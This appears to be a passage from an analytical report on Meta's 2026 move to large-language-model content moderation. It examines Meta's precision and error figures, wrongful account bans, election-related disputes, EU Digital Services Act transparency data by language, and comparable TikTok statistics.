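In several of the cases above, software passed a doubtful post to a human reviewer, who got it wrong. During 2026, Meta gave much of that reviewing to large language models. The company says the models make fewer mistakes than the people they replace. That may be true on average, but it is hard to tell from Meta's figures whether it holds for drug posts, threats or memes, or for users who write in smaller languages.

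### Fewer removals, then fewer reviewers

The change began in January 2025, when Meta limited its proactive enforcement, in which software looks for violations that nobody has reported, to illegal and severe content such as terrorism, child exploitation, drugs and fraud. Meta wanted to reduce wrongful removals. It later said that its enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025.

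Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta did not explain how it calculated that figure. Mistakes could have halved without any improvement in accuracy. Spam removals, for example, fell from 730 million to 366 million over the same period. If the share removed by mistake stayed the same, the number of wrongful removals fell by about half.

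In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would bring in more advanced AI systems over the next few years and rely less on the outside companies that supply many of its reviewers. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) describes these systems as tools built on large language models. Meta promised to deploy each one only after it consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still play a key role in the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

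By June, language models had replaced people for about half of all review requests, according to a Financial Times report summarised in heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta planned to raise the share to 90% or more for some types of content by the end of the year. The 90% refers to review requests of those types, although the headline of Hutchinson's article suggests it refers to Meta's review staff. The newspaper's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save billions of dollars to help pay for its investments in AI. Meta denied this and said the models did better work.

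Software already made most removals without a reviewer, so half of review requests is much less than half of all moderation. But review requests include many of the hardest cases. The example post in the first section, captioned "Sleep well, Dana", went to a person after scoring 0.72 for "threat", but a similar post might now go to a language model.

The number of Meta moderators for the European Union has also fallen. According to Social Media Today, the company reported about 7,700 in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its next report.

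### The same mistakes as 0.1% and as 10%

In December 2025, Meta published its first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. It also states that users produced hundreds of billions of posts and other items on the two platforms that quarter. Meta removed less than 1% of them, and mistaken removals made up less than 0.1% of all items.

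The 0.1% figure allows up to 100 million mistakes for every 100 billion posts. If Meta removed 1 billion of those posts and 100 million of the removals were wrong, the mistakes would be 0.1% of all posts but 10% of removals. The 10% matters more to someone whose post was removed. The 0.1% can stay low even if the software handles drill lyrics or reclaimed slurs badly, because the total includes billions of harmless posts such as holiday photos.

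Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026. The share of Instagram removals that were wrong fell from as much as 13% to about 8% while language models took over more of the work. This fits Meta's claim that the models are more accurate, although other changes could have contributed and Facebook's figure barely moved.

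Meta estimates precision by having people check a sample of the posts it has removed. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may label the same post, with a third to settle any disagreement. The labellers apply Meta's rules, so they would have counted the removal of the ayahuasca post as correct under the rules at the time. Labellers who don't know a dialect or a hand sign can also repeat the original reviewer's mistake. Meta combines samples in several languages into one worldwide estimate for each platform, which could hide low precision in any one language.

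Overall precision can also hide problems with particular kinds of post. In the European Union, spam made up nearly half of Instagram's removals of ordinary posts in the first half of 2025, while the category that includes drugs and firearms made up less than 2%. If the mix were the same worldwide, a drop in precision from 90% to 50% for that category would lower overall precision by less than one percentage point.

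Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company measures precision separately for different harms before adding up its mistakes, because the figure for spam would be misleading for incitement to violence. Meta could therefore use the same data to compare its precision on threats or drug posts with the average.

Quarterly figures can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a bug in late 2025 that more than doubled false positives for a very brief period. If false positives double for three days, the quarter's total rises by only about 3%, but twice as many people lose a post by mistake on those days.

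Precision also doesn't account for the harmful posts that Meta misses. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta had said in March that it was starting to use AI to measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this, so part of the drop could be due to the new method. The measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram had recently risen only because Meta changed how it trained reviewers, whose labels are used in the estimate.

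### Thirteen per cent fewer mistakes than people

Meta's most direct evidence for the switch comes from tests since March 2026 that compared the language models with its own reviewers. The models made 13% fewer errors and caught 10% more violations, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*.

Suppose reviewers correctly remove 700 posts and wrongly remove 100. If "mistakes" means wrongful removals, a model with Meta's reported advantage (10% more correct removals and 13% fewer mistakes) would correctly remove 770 posts and wrongly remove 87. Precision would rise from 87.5% to 89.8%. That would be a worthwhile improvement, but Meta's statements don't include the error rates behind the 13% figure or specify whether it counts missed violations.

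The total number of mistakes could still increase, because a model can review far more posts than people can for the same money. If Meta had it review twice as many posts, and it made 13% fewer mistakes per post, the total would go up by 74%.

Mistakes can also increase for some users even when the total falls. For example, reviewers might make 1,000 mistakes, 900 on posts in English and 100 on posts in other languages. A model that makes 720 mistakes on the English posts and 150 on the others makes 870 in total, which is 13% fewer, but 50% more on posts in other languages. Meta has not broken down its 13% figure by language, so the figure is consistent with either this outcome or an improvement for everyone.

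The models learned from past decisions by human reviewers, including decisions on appeals. That training can average out one tired reviewer's mistake, but not a misunderstanding that most reviewers share. Human reviewers also do poorly on some posts, so a model can outperform them there without being accurate. Two reviewers in a row misjudged the question about Adderall, and the same happened with the wampum belt post. A model could make 13% fewer mistakes overall while getting every post like these wrong.

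When Meta described its latest test results in November, it still quoted the same two percentages. By then it had told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. The two models could make different mistakes even if their average scores were the same.

### Slang, emoji and smaller languages

Meta said in its March announcement that the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas it previously covered around 80 languages. It said they can also adapt to "niche subcultures" and to code words, slang and emoji that change quickly or differ between regions. A system that did this well might recognise that a clapping-hands emoji can stand for a shooting in some Chicago neighbourhoods.

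The test results in the announcement concern scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, not hate, threats or a particular community's slang. The systems stopped 5,000 login-theft attempts a day that no review team had caught, and helped cut user reports about impersonation of the most targeted celebrities by more than 80%. They also found twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower. In one example, the system combined several clues, some of them visual, to identify a fake sports shop that displayed a genuine logo alongside unusually low prices and a suspicious web address.

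A model that can process a language may still judge posts in it poorly. In the independent tests on Arabic memes, every general model given only instructions missed more than half of the hateful ones, though none of those models was Meta's.

In a Guardian report published on 25 November 2026, Meta employees disputed the claim about nuance. They said the AI systems often fail to understand it, particularly in languages other than English, and take down posts that should stay up. In *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, an account of that report, Harrison Dupré (2026) adds that some of the remaining teams had only half their former staff. One employee said getting help with a complicated case had become much harder, even for users who know someone at Meta.

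Meta replied that it applies the same rules to everyone and that claims of political bias are baseless. It repeated the 13% and 10% figures and said that people can appeal. Both figures are averages, so Meta did not answer the complaint about other languages. The employees' account is also limited. They gave no error counts, and people who have watched colleagues lose their jobs may notice the software's failures more than its successes. Meta could settle the question by publishing its test results for each language.

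### Accounts disabled by mistake

Wrongly banning an account does more damage than wrongly removing a post, because the user can lose years of posts and sometimes a business. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) summarises several cases that the New York Times investigated. Camille Hanson and her husband, who live in Portugal, taught English through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion, citing fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review.

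Athenia Rodney, who has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, lost her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers took control of them. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but recovered the accounts only after the newspaper intervened. Meta also restored an influencer's account, banned it again days later over copyright, then restored it a second time.

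A Meta spokesman said that the company's older tools, not the new ones, had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. If so, these cases are not evidence against the language models. Five cases selected by journalists also can't show how often the new tools make the same mistake. They do show how important appeals are, whichever tool makes the first decision. More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have humans review appeals.

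Wrongful bans were common before Meta introduced the new systems. In the first half of 2025, Instagram terminated about 43.7 million accounts in the European Union, 92% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025). Users filed 11.9 million appeals, and Instagram restored 4.6 million accounts. Most of the terminations were for "account integrity", which probably consists largely of fake accounts. For fraud and deception, the reason Meta gave Hanson, Instagram terminated about 171,000 accounts and restored 45,000, half the number of appeals. Instagram may have terminated some of the restored accounts in an earlier period, so the figures do not give an exact error rate.

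Account takedowns on Meta's platforms appear to have increased in 2026. The group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 in all of 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month, according to bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). But more people may have known where to report a takedown, and a recorded takedown is not necessarily a mistake.

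The Oversight Board has usually ruled on posts rather than accounts. In the drill case, it could not review the post on Chinx's own account because Meta had deleted the account. In the second half of 2025, the board agreed for the first time to review Meta's approach to disabling accounts, according to Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. Such a review could examine both the original decisions and the appeals process, while rulings on single posts can do so only indirectly.

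### No Kings and Lula's campaign

Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, describes two disputes during the autumn 2026 elections that drew attention to Meta's automation. On 17 October, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account disappeared for about 90 minutes, and its administrators could not use it for several hours.

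Meta first said the account had been posting, sharing or commenting unusually often. This suggests a rate limit, which Meta uses to stop automated accounts from acting too quickly. The next day, Meta said its network security systems had detected someone using a tool based on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to read profiles and posts. Both explanations concern the account's behavior, not a classifier misreading a picture and its caption.

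President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign complained to Brazil's electoral court on 10 October that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. It alleged that Meta had restricted the sharing of some of Lula's posts. It also cited comments calling Bolsonaro a "future prisoner", which Meta's automatic translation had turned into "future president". The newspaper Folha de S. Paulo reported that Meta's staff had acknowledged in internal messages that Lula's accounts faced restrictions that Bolsonaro's did not.

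Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. The court ordered it to treat them equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Meta then listed 17 measures, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. Electoral prosecutors argued that the errors differed between the candidates and that this undermined Meta's explanation. Bolsonaro's campaign also complained of unfair treatment. Lula won the runoff on 25 October, and by early November the court had not decided whether to fine Meta.

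Nobody has shown that an image-and-text classifier caused either incident. The Brazilian translation error resembles those in the tests on translated memes, but it changed what readers saw under a post and, as far as is known, did not lead Meta to remove anything. The incidents are better evidence of the limits of Meta's explanations, since outsiders could not check them and Meta changed the one for No Kings overnight.

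### What European law makes platforms disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives users and researchers some ways to check such decisions. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must tell the user why, and whether it used automated means. Platforms also submit these reasons to a public database. A user can complain to the platform, which must not decide complaints by automated means alone. The Hansons run their business from Portugal, so if software alone rejected their appeal, as Constantin's account suggests, Meta may have broken that rule.

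The largest platforms must also publish indicators of how accurate their automated moderation is, broken down by official EU language. The law does not set a maximum error rate. Meta chose to report the share of automated removals that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram together in the first half of 2025. The table shows this rate for ordinary posts on Instagram in some languages, along with the number of reviewers who worked on EU content in each language for both platforms.

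| Language | Automated removals reversed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 6.1% | 3,045 |
| Italian | 6.6% | 343 |
| English | 6.7% | 310 |
| German | 7.1% | 635 |
| Maltese | 9.1% | 1 |
| Polish | 10.7% | 135 |
| Finnish | 18.2% | 22 |
| Dutch | 21.3% | 111 |
| Danish | 22.1% | 23 |

Instagram reversed more than one in five automated removals in Danish, over three times the rate in English. The software may have been less accurate in Danish, but Danish users may also have appealed more often or won a larger share of their appeals. A shortage of reviewers does not fully explain the differences between languages, since the rate was fairly low in Maltese, which had one reviewer, and high in Dutch, which had 111. All these figures predate the switch to language models, so they could serve as a baseline for testing Meta's claim to handle more languages well.

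The table covers only official EU languages, so it leaves out Arabic and Turkish, which millions of people in the EU speak. It also cannot show differences between dialects or between groups who write in the same language. An English rate of 6.7% could combine a much higher rate for African American English with a lower one for everyone else.

Meta acknowledges that reversals also miss some mistakes. If a user doesn't appeal, a wrongful removal usually stays in place and doesn't raise the reversal rate. This may be one reason the rate was only 4.1% when Meta's own sampling later found that about 10% of removals worldwide were wrong, although the two figures cover different periods and places. A platform could also lower its reversal rate by making appeals harder.

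The same report gives figures by type of violation for ordinary Instagram posts in the EU, again for the first half of 2025.

| Violation | Posts removed | Removed automatically | Appeals | Restored, as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful conduct | 1,443,511 | 89% | 217,371 | 16% |
| Violence and incitement | 795,894 | 61% | 107,074 | 19% |
| Restricted goods and services | 269,154 | 35% | 54,739 | 48% |
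| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 1,702,347 | 92% | 364,143 | 59% |
| All violations | 14,311,501 | 86% | 1,494,708 | 37% |

People rather than software made most of the removals for restricted goods, which include drugs, and nearly half of the appeals in that category succeeded. This partly supports Meta's view that its human reviewers' work could be improved. Appeals about hate seldom succeeded, but this does not prove that the removals were right, because the second reviewer may repeat the first one's mistake, as happened with the wampum belt.

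Users who lose an appeal can go to an independent body certified under the DSA, though its decisions do not bind the platform. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe (*Transparency Report*, 2026), handles disputes about six platforms, including Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026 (Davies, 2026). eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that certified bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved, while platforms reversed about 30% of 165 million contested decisions. People are more likely to contest decisions they think are wrong, so neither percentage is an error rate for moderation overall.

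The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta does not give users adequate ways to report illegal content or challenge moderation decisions, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. If the appeals process discourages users from challenging decisions, the number of reversals will understate Meta's mistakes even more.

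### TikTok's figures

TikTok automates even more of its removals. Drecksler (2026) reports in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* that the company took down about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review. It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024, although it had added 64 since the previous half-year.

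TikTok reported that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If the same share held in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of the automated removals in the EU were wrong. TikTok (2025) reported 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, but that figure covered its moderation systems in general, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that its software got worse.

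TikTok's 97.6% is hard to compare with Meta's precision of 91% or 92%, because Meta's figures are worldwide and include removals by people, while TikTok's covers only automated decisions in the EU. If TikTok counted a decision as correct unless it was reversed on appeal, the closest figure for Meta would be the 95.9% of automated removals that it did not reverse, and most of the gap would disappear.
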